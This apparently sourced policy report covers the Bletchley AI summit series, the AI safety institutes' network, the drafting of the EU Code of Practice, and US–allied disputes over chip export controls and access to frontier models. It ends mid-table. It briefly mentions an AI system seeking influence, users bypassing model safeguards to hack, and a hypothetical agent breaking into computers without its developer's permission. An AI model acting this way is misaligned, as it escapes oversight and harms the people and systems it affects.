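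According to TIME, Sunak asked the executives at the 24 May meeting why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration only came out on 30 May. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. Without minutes, it is impossible to say whether the companies or the prime minister first suggested the summit.

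Google DeepMind's presence in London helped. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said in an interview that it gave politicians access to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and his team. ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* also records his view that Sunak saw limited time to act and believed Britain was small and nimble enough to do so.

Sunak visited Washington in June 2023 and asked for President Biden's backing. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treats this request as evidence that Britain was the junior partner, while Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* says the two countries led the meeting together.

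Participants' descriptions of their own roles need some care, because several people tend to be credited with leading a successful event. Clifford and a senior official, Jonathan Black, were the prime minister's representatives, and Clifford says he worked on the summit for ten weeks before a two-week handover. The Oxford Martin School's biography *Henry de Zoete* says that de Zoete, another adviser, led the UK's approach to AI, including the summit and the founding of the AI Safety Institute. These descriptions don't contradict each other, since one person can direct policy while others negotiate. Ritchie and colleagues were not entirely outsiders either, since they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is on the guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

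Sunak also got the three companies to promise early access to their models. British officials then asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused because they feared that other governments would demand the same. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could run most of the tests they wanted through a chat interface. In return, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. TIME reports that officials privately called the request for weights a mistake, an admission that is more convincing than most insider accounts because it does not flatter the officials who made it.

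The arrangement continued without legal backing. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that in 2026 Anthropic gave only one non-American body, the British institute, access to Claude Mythos to assess the model's safety.

### The guest list and the argument over China

Britain invited governments from every inhabited continent, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. However, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that 20 of the 40 industry organisations on the official guest list had headquarters in the United States.

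The invitation to China caused the most trouble. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reports that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him a week before the summit that she was "deeply disturbed" and urged him to withdraw the invitation. Other members of his party agreed. Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without China. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* reports that even after China had accepted, Sunak would not say with "100% certainty" that its officials would come.

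Clifford, who travelled to Beijing before the summit, describes the talks there as "pushing on an open door". He found that Chinese researchers were already discussing the same risks as Western researchers, including AI systems that copy themselves or help with biological or nuclear weapons. He was unsure whether they had taken the list from Western debates.

He also says the organisers planned two layers of agreement: a "thin" global layer that included China, and "thick" cooperation among Western countries. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post is consistent with this account, reporting that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one meeting on the safety and security risks of AI.

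Clifford also thought the timing mattered. In late 2023 American chip controls seemed to be working and China felt far behind, so it had a reason to talk. By the interview a few months later, Chinese confidence had recovered, and he doubted that in May 2024 China would have signed even the Bletchley text. If he is right, the export rules helped bring China into the safety talks.

Later events only partly support his theory. China attended the Seoul summit that May and did not sign, as the theory predicts. But it signed the Paris statement in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese developers more confident than ever. The Paris statement was easier to sign because it required little on frontier risks, and two summits are too few to settle the question.

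### Who drafted the Bletchley Declaration

British officials wrote the draft and circulated it to the other governments. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, obtained a version dated 16 October 2023, which can be compared with the text ministers agreed to on 1 November.

| Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
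| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

Sunak wanted other countries to accept the word "catastrophic", and they did. The negotiators removed "dangerous" in two places and dropped the idea of an AI system seeking influence for itself. Britain therefore kept the structure and the main claim, but other governments, or British officials anticipating their objections, softened the wording.

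The European Commission asked for a process of international collaboration and for consistency with the EU's AI legislation. The final text allows countries to classify risks according to their own "applicable legal frameworks", which would have satisfied the second request. The documents do not show who proposed that phrase. The British government published only the finished declaration, so the changes in the table are known only because someone leaked the October draft.

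Britain had less control over events at the summit itself. Sunak had announced the "world's first AI safety institute" the week before. On the first day, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would create its own, and Vice-President Kamala Harris gave an AI policy speech away from the summit. Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". A British official replied that Washington had disclosed its plan for an institute months earlier and that the two governments had coordinated the announcement. Both accounts may be right, since Britain could have agreed to the timing and still lost some attention.

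### From safety to investment

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, describe the early summits as an "improvised sequence" that depended heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly. The host chose the theme and most of the guests. Henry de Zoete was one of the memo's main writers, and it drew on a workshop that included organisers of previous summits. Its account of how the series ran is therefore well informed, but its praise for the results deserves less weight.

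| Date | Host | Title or theme | Leading governments that attended but did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Summit | None |
| May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | China |
| February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | US, UK |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | None |
| June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – |

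Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and kept a share of the drafting, with de Zoete as its co-lead negotiator. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, including China, which did not sign the ministers' statement. Since 27 countries did sign, at least eight of them, including Kenya and the Netherlands, are missing from the list. The summit was partly virtual, so those governments may have joined remotely, or they may only have approved the text.

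The summit agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, where it covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. In Paris the French government added work on jobs, culture and the public interest. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this a turn to "boosterism".

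Britain and the United States, which had led the Bletchley summit, refused to sign the statement in Paris. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there and warned against heavy regulation. The American objection was therefore closer to the opposite of Britain's public one. Some observers suspected that Britain also wanted to avoid a disagreement with the new Trump administration. British officials denied this, and no published document confirms or disproves it.

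Kraus considers the change of US president a major cause of the move away from safety, though not the only one. France began planning its summit before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. It had also changed its position on regulation by then. France had proposed including general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Then a French company, Mistral, raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the Act could kill the company. In late 2023, only 18 months after its proposal, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for such models. This order of events supports Kraus's argument that governments with an AI company to protect became less interested in restricting AI.

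The G7 changed in the same direction. Its 2023 code of conduct recommended testing for dangerous capabilities, but Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. Counting words is a crude method, and Kraus also lists safety work that continued, such as joint testing by the institutes.

The New Delhi summit focused mainly on access to AI and its economic benefits, a theme India set as host. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration. The public record is thinner than for Bletchley, and the published text does not show who wrote particular passages or who asked for others to be removed. Some governments may still have objected during drafting, since a government that got a phrase removed in private would have no reason to reject the final text in public.

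The Swiss government will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity, and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit.

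The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Switzerland prepared its bid with India and plans to work with the Emirates. This resembles the "troika" of past, present and future hosts that Velasco and colleagues recommended in 2025. They also wanted a core group of leading AI countries to choose the host and keep the summits focused on advanced AI, but neither has happened. Swiss President Guy Parmelin instead urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance.

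### The institutes' network

*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, credits the agency's own testing centre, CAISI, with founding the network in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the same date but names no founder.

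At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to launch the network, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The US government announced the network's members that autumn and held the first meeting in San Francisco in November, with the American institute as chair. NIST's claim is accurate about the meeting but leaves out the earlier agreement at the summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted. It also uses the name CAISI, which the American institute did not have until June 2025.

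Countries could join without having their own institute. Australia was a member from the start but announced its institute only a year later. Neither the American nor the British account explains why Kenya joined. Kenya had attended the Bletchley summit, and the network would otherwise have had no African member. It also had unusually good relations with the host, the United States. Raimondo visited Nairobi in April 2024 and agreed a joint statement on AI there, and Biden received Kenya's president on a state visit in May. The most likely explanation is therefore that the United States invited Kenya, but this is inferred from the timing.

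China's absence is easier to explain, because the network grew out of a Seoul text that China did not sign and belongs to what Clifford called the thick layer of Western cooperation. Institutes that test unreleased American models also have obvious reasons not to compare detailed methods with a government the United States regards as its main rival. China had no single national institute at the time, but that alone cannot have kept it out, since Australia joined without one.

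The members changed the network's name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, removing the word "safety". Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February, and the United States had renamed its institute CAISI in June. Kraus notes that CAISI's new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The British government described the network's new name as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

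The network's focus changed along with its name. In San Diego, the members discussed how to measure AI systems well, whether or not the thing measured is dangerous. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points of agreement, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. It also lists unsettled questions, including whether a test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, which a network devoted to safety would be unlikely to leave open.

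Britain became the network's coordinator at the same meeting. The British press release emphasizes this, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of leading "from the front". NIST's account, published two months later, does not mention it. NIST says that CAISI hosted the meeting, that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests".

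The network's first guidance document helps to judge between these accounts. The members completed it in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American text on automated testing. This is good evidence, because British officials had no reason to exaggerate the American contribution. Britain organised the work, and the United States supplied the most important starting text. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes also contributed, each writing a paper on one of the open questions.

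### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The British government proposed this report before the Bletchley summit. Milligan and Deutsch saw a document suggesting that academics from different countries compile an annual "state of the science" review of existing research, and that each government at the summit nominate an expert. The final arrangement followed this plan closely.

Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, to chair it. Three groups had a part in the text:

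- **The writers**, a team of researchers working under Bengio, drafted the chapters.
- **The government panel**, with nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, commented on drafts.
- **The secretariat**, which the British government provided, managed the process.

Bengio and the writers had the final say on the report, so a Chinese or American nominee could object to a passage but not veto it. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

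An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out for the Seoul summit. The first full version (2025), with contributions from more than 90 experts, came out for the Paris summit. British and French ministers wrote forewords. The French one ends with the slogan "safety brings trust!", which suggests how a government more interested in adoption could still use the report.

Britain influenced the report mainly by deciding to create it, choosing its chair and limiting its subject to general-purpose AI. The report's formal independence limited what officials could do after that. It is harder to judge how much the panel's comments changed the report, because the published versions name the nominees but omit their comments.

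### Who wrote the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting of the Code. Nine of them, including Bengio, were responsible for what became the chapter on safety and security. Another of the nine was Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. A third, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote both the British history by Ritchie and colleagues and the memo on the summits. A fourth, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped the British government set up its institute, which is relevant when weighing the drafters' later praise for it.

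This overlap is the best available explanation for the similarity between European and British ideas about frontier safety, because the same people carried those ideas from one document to another. Velasco and colleagues say that the Code built on commitments from earlier summits, and Anderljung and Bengio, who both contributed to the memo, were in a position to know. The overlap also means that people working in Montreal, California and Britain drafted part of an EU text, although the Commission had chosen them and could have rejected their work.

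Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the consultation, among them companies, academics, campaign groups and EU member states. They could comment in writing on three drafts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access.

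The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since developers know most about how they test their models and the Code would achieve little if none of them signed it. The workshops gave developers access, but showing that a company changed the text would require comparing what it asked for with successive drafts. The most important comparison is between the third draft, published on 11 March, and the final Code, published on 10 July, two months after its deadline. It is also the hardest to make, because the Commission published no drafts in those four months, when developers were deciding whether to sign.

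## Disputes that show who decides

When two governments want different rules, the outcome is evidence of which of them can impose, delay or refuse a rule. The evidence is strongest when both governments stated their demands beforehand and the result is public. It is weaker when a government exaggerated its opening demands or changed its mind for reasons other than pressure from the other side.

Since 2019 the United States has usually obtained most of what it wanted from its allies, though sometimes many months late and in a form the allies chose. It has had less success with China, which can retaliate. The allies have been weakest in disputes over access to American AI models, because they control nothing comparable.

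### The EUV licence of 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export an EUV machine, costing about $150 million, to a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the US Commerce Department had looked for a way to block the sale directly. Its officials found that less than 25% of the machine was American, too little for US export law to apply.

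American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch. Reuters reported that the Pentagon held several rounds of talks with Dutch officials and that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also lobbied. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, American officials gave the Dutch an intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology. Soon afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine.

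This is unusually good evidence of American influence, because the Dutch government had already made the opposite decision. It is less clear how the influence worked. Rutte's government may have given in to pressure, or it may have concluded from the intelligence that the sale was a mistake. Either way, only the Dutch government had the legal power to refuse.

### The understanding of January 2023

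The American rules of October 2022 immediately restricted US toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could still sell Chinese chipmakers many machines that the US government wanted to keep from them. The Biden administration pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, and both countries' prime ministers visited Washington in January 2023. On 27 January, officials from the three governments reached an understanding but did not publish it.

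Japan's controls took effect about nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls about eleven months after. Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, though ASML was also working through older orders, so the delay explains only part of the rise.

The United States was also involved in individual Dutch licensing cases. In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its immersion machines. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked the company to cancel some shipments before the new controls fully applied.

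The allies resisted longer over servicing. In April 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the United States was asking allies to stop their companies from servicing some equipment in China. That summer, according to Bloomberg, the administration warned the allies that it might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron. Bloomberg also reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it restricted sales and servicing further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needed for cars.

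BIS exempted equipment from both countries when it widened the rule in December 2024, although servicing in China continued. The allies had held out on servicing, at least in part. Two years after Estevez's request, a release from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) still listed servicing among the "loopholes" that Congress needed to close.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which Republican and Democratic senators introduced in April 2026, would attach a deadline to the threat of 2024. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making equipment. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's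 equipment. It would do so through the foreign direct product rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the 150 days began then, they would end on 30 May 2027. That schedule is tight by past standards. Although Japan and the Netherlands had already agreed to act, Japan took 177 days after the understanding of January 2023 to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands took 217.

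The bill as introduced covers five Chinese chip companies (ChangXin Memory Technologies, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC) and all their factories, subsidiaries and affiliates. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that licence applications for new equipment, spare parts and technical support would face a presumption of denial. Commerce Department officials now assess each subsidiary or affiliate separately and can choose to approve a licence. Under the bill, the restrictions would automatically apply to a subsidiary that SMIC set up next year. Supporters hope this would stop Chinese companies from buying machines for an older factory and moving them to an advanced one.

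The sponsors' main argument is about security. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the bill would cut off equipment China "desperately needs" to build its own chip industry. The sponsors also think the current arrangement is unfair to American toolmakers, which face tighter limits than foreign competitors.

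ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicts that the servicing limits will matter most. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts suggest that without this help, all the advanced tools in China would stop working within a year. Nobody has tested that estimate, and Chinese engineers would presumably learn to do some of the work themselves. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether China's factories would run short of working machines before Chinese companies could replace them.

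The Dutch government's larger objection is to who would decide. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. He also said it would put Europe's chip industry at a disadvantage. ASML has a lot to lose, since Chinese customers provided 29.1% of its sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). Its service and upgrade business brought in another €8.2 billion worldwide, only some of it from China.

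In June 2026, Dutch ministers went to Washington for the second time in a short period to lobby over U.S. plans for new restrictions on ASML's exports. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes Sjoerdsma, one of the ministers, as irritated after meeting his American counterpart. The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration in the same week, so joining the American partnership did not settle the dispute.

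By late November the Dutch had won support from other Europeans. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, and President Macron, speaking beside him, called for solidarity with member states under economic pressure. The French trade minister said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". Much of this comes from Chinese state media, which have an interest in playing up quarrels among Western governments, though they attribute the statements to Reuters and Bloomberg. None of the officials threatened specific measures against the United States.

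Sjoerdsma's immediate aim was to get the MATCH Act out of the US defence bill, because Congress passes that bill every year and anything attached to it is likely to become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two other bills on chip exports, and that a House committee had advanced versions of all three.

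On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned it from doing so.

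The bill's prospects then became less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that lawmakers were speeding up the export-control package after questioning Nvidia's chief executive. Both reports could be right if Congress passes the other two bills and leaves the MATCH Act for 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December for more talks.

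The softer servicing rule may partly result from Dutch lobbying, but it does not meet the main Dutch objection, since the permission would still come from Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that Sjoerdsma plans to ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passes. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, but that was a regulation, which the administration could withdraw by itself. The MATCH Act would be a statute that takes discretion away from the Commerce Department.

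According to Stan, the Dutch have "mostly bent to US pressure" in the past. If they did so again within the 150 days, Dutch officials would still sign the export licences, but Congress would have decided which machines need them and how strict the policy must be. The Netherlands would then be following the rules more than helping to write them.

### The order against Anthropic

The American government did not need its allies' help to cut off foreign access to two AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a weaker version of Mythos 5, to the public three days earlier. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

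Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for hacking. The order barred only foreigners from using them, but Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
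- The export regulations let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that either power clearly authorizes an order this broad. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the order did not identify any such item. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. The military-intelligence power concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Chinese and Russians.

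The department's case was stronger on the facts than on the law. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to fear that foreign intelligence services would use the models. The firm also suggests that the order can be read more narrowly, as an attempt by BIS to control dangerous outputs rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general.

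Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. BIS was more cautious in its data-centre rule five months later, which did not rely on treating remote access as an export. BIS may have doubted the theory behind the June order, or controlling chips may just have been simpler.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. More than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees could now use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A French engineer at one of these institutions could therefore use the model, but a French company could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable, for 18 days in all.

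Allied governments had no say in these decisions. As written, the order covered even the British AI Security Institute, which had tested an earlier Mythos model. Semafor reported that European and other allied officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. American officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a telecommunications company in South Korea, a US ally.

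The dispute left the government with a commitment from Anthropic, recorded in Lutnick's letter, to work with officials on how it releases models. On the day of the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. The executive order of 2 June had made this kind of cooperation voluntary, but developers had a much stronger reason to cooperate after the Commerce Department showed it could take a model off the market within a day.

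### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in mid-June, while both models were switched off. Their governments discussed access to advanced AI for "trusted partners", which would presumably have allowed approved countries or organisations to use American models without waiting for separate permission.

The G7 could have agreed on such a list, but only the United States could have given it legal effect, because the licence requirement was American. The other six members had little to bargain with, since none had a comparable model to withhold and all wanted access to the American ones.

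No G7 scheme of this kind appears to exist as of early December 2026. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which also used the phrase "trusted partners", did take effect, but it applied to American institutions that the Commerce Department had chosen. Semafor reported the same day that governments and companies outside the United States did not know when they would get access. They would probably have known if the leaders had settled a procedure at Evian. The return of Fable 5 a few days later may have made the matter less urgent.

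The top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule was the closest thing to a legal list of trusted countries. The United States alone drew up that list and later dropped it. An access scheme based on American export law could end the same way unless the other members obtained a commitment that the United States could not withdraw.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have discussed AI directly since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was one sentence long and had no enforcement mechanism, but it showed that the two governments could accept the same narrow limit while the chip controls continued.

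Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, and American and Chinese representatives met again in November. One subject was a channel for the two governments to warn each other quickly about AI incidents. For example, if an AI agent broke into Chinese computers without its developer's permission, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was not a state attack. They also reportedly discussed "minimum guardrails", but neither government appears to have published what these would be.

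The two presidents disagreed on anything broader. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for international cooperation. Xi risked little by calling for common rules that Trump had already ruled out, and his call does not show that China would let foreign inspectors test its models.

The United States could put pressure on China through advanced chips, and China could put pressure on the United States through rare earths. Around the time of the talks, both kept their main controls and put forward new ones, but each also extended its suspension of a far-reaching rule that November. By threatening to withhold something American companies needed, China had obtained what the Netherlands was seeking in Washington, a pause in an American rule that reached its companies abroad.

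Trump also faced pressure at home. When he met Xi in September, Schumer and Senator Andy Kim, both sponsors of the MATCH Act, held a news conference with Senator Elizabeth Warren about the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the news conference as part of a Democratic effort to influence the president's dealings with China. If Congress wrote chip controls into law, the president would find it harder to give them up in negotiations.

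No other government took part in these talks. That left out the EU and Britain, which have helped write safety rules, and developing countries, although Chinese diplomats often present China as their advocate. An agreement between the two governments could still have worldwide effects, because American and Chinese developers made 90% of the frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025. If both governments imposed the same guardrails on their own developers, most of the models available to users in other countries would have those guardrails.

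### What each side could do

| Dispute | Main demand | Means of pressure | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV licence, 2018–2019 | US: stop one sale | Intelligence and lobbying | Dutch government did not renew the licence |
| Other chip-making tools, 2022–2024 | US: match its controls | Lobbying, then a threat to extend US rules | Dutch and Japanese controls, months later; servicing continued |
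| MATCH Act, 2026 | Members of Congress: match US controls, including on servicing | A 150-day deadline | Congress undecided; servicing provision softened |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | US: no foreign access without a licence | Compulsory order | Both models off worldwide; American institutions regained Mythos 5 first |
| Evian talks, June 2026 | Allies: dependable access | Little beyond persuasion | No G7 scheme apparent |
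| US–China talks, 2026 | US: no global regulation; China: cooperation | Chips and rare earths | Talks on narrow measures; no common rules |

The United States wrote rules in every dispute, but through different parts of its government. The Commerce Department acted alone against Anthropic, while Congress wrote the MATCH Act partly to limit that department's choices. Foreign governments therefore have to deal with both, since a promise from the president would not protect the Netherlands, for example, from a new statute.

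The Netherlands and Japan helped write the rules when the dispute was about machines that their own companies make. They could delay and narrow the rules, and for some time they refused the ones on servicing. When the dispute turned to AI models, Japan had to follow rules it did not write, as did Britain, France and the other G7 members. The difference is better explained by control over something the United States needed, which also fits the case of China. Alliance cannot explain it, because these countries were as closely allied with the United States in June 2026 as in 2023.

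These cases are a biased sample of relations between governments, because disputes become public when a government thinks an objection might work or when its voters expect one. Suppose 40 governments dislike a new American rule. Thirty-six expect to lose and say nothing, while four object and two of them win a change. Someone who studied only the open disputes would find that objecting works half the time, but only 5% of the unhappy governments got the rule changed.

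The opposite bias is also possible, since American officials may drop a proposal before announcing it if they expect the Dutch or Chinese government to resist. Such cases leave no public record either, and omitting them makes those governments look weaker than they are.

Dutch objections are also easier to observe than most because ministers have to explain themselves in parliament. The MATCH Act would affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron too, yet most of the public protests have come from the Netherlands and other European countries. The Japanese government may agree with the bill's aims, be negotiating in private or see no point in objecting publicly. Similarly, the public record does not show whether Washington asked Taiwan to restrict sales to Huawei and SMIC in 2025.

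In the 2019 EUV case, the Dutch government changed its mind under American pressure but did not announce this. The full story came out about six months later, only because people who knew of the talks spoke to Reuters. Without them, the American role could easily have gone unnoticed, because outsiders would have seen only a Dutch company waiting for a Dutch licence.

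## Studies of whether the rules change what others do

A government can win a dispute over a rule that then has little effect on what others do. Studies of companies and trade show that American export controls change behaviour. Suppliers drop Chinese customers, and those customers shrink and buy more from Chinese suppliers. There is much less evidence that the EU's safety rules affect what AI developers do outside Europe.

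### Why the effects are hard to measure

Economists estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies it affects with similar companies it doesn't, because nobody can observe a world in which the United States never restricted chips. If sales fall by 10% in the first group and rise by 5% in the second, they estimate that the rule lowered sales growth by 15 percentage points.

Comparing purchases before and after a rule takes effect is misleading if companies prepare for it. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker normally buys 100 machines a year. It expects a ban, so it buys 150 the year before and 50 the year after. Its purchases appear to fall by two-thirds, although it bought 200 machines over the two years, the same as it normally would. Similar stockpiling may explain the surge in ASML's sales to China in 2023.

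Safety rules raise the same problem, since some developers that published frameworks early may have done so because they expected a law.

### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its restricted lists, and compared them with similar exporters to China. The affected suppliers cut ties with the listed customers, as intended. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were not targeted, perhaps fearing that those companies would resell the goods or be listed themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

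These suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Their share prices dropped by about 2.5%, a loss of roughly $130 billion across 156 companies.

The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers. They also seem to have bought more from non-American companies, whose revenue rose, particularly in countries allied with the United States. When the United States alone restricts a product, some of the business therefore goes to its allies' companies. This helps explain why it pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments so hard in 2022 and 2023, and why those governments had bargaining power.

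*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List. It estimates that listing cut their revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It finds no clear effect on solvency, which suggests the companies shrank without going bankrupt.

The solvency result is weaker than it looks because the study included only companies with at least three years of data after listing, which excluded any that closed quickly. The data also can't show whether a listed company moved business into a new affiliate, which would look like shrinkage. The comparison with unlisted companies could also skew the estimate. The true effect of the controls is larger than 58% if American suppliers also abandoned unlisted Chinese companies, as Crosignani and colleagues found, but smaller if unlisted companies picked up orders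 that listed ones lost.

### Sales of chip-making tools

American toolmakers still sell a great deal to China. Tom's Hardware gives the figures for fiscal 2025, and applying the previous year's shares to each company's total sales gives the figures for 2024:

| Company | China's share of sales, 2024 | China's share, 2025 | Sales to China, 2024 | Sales to China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
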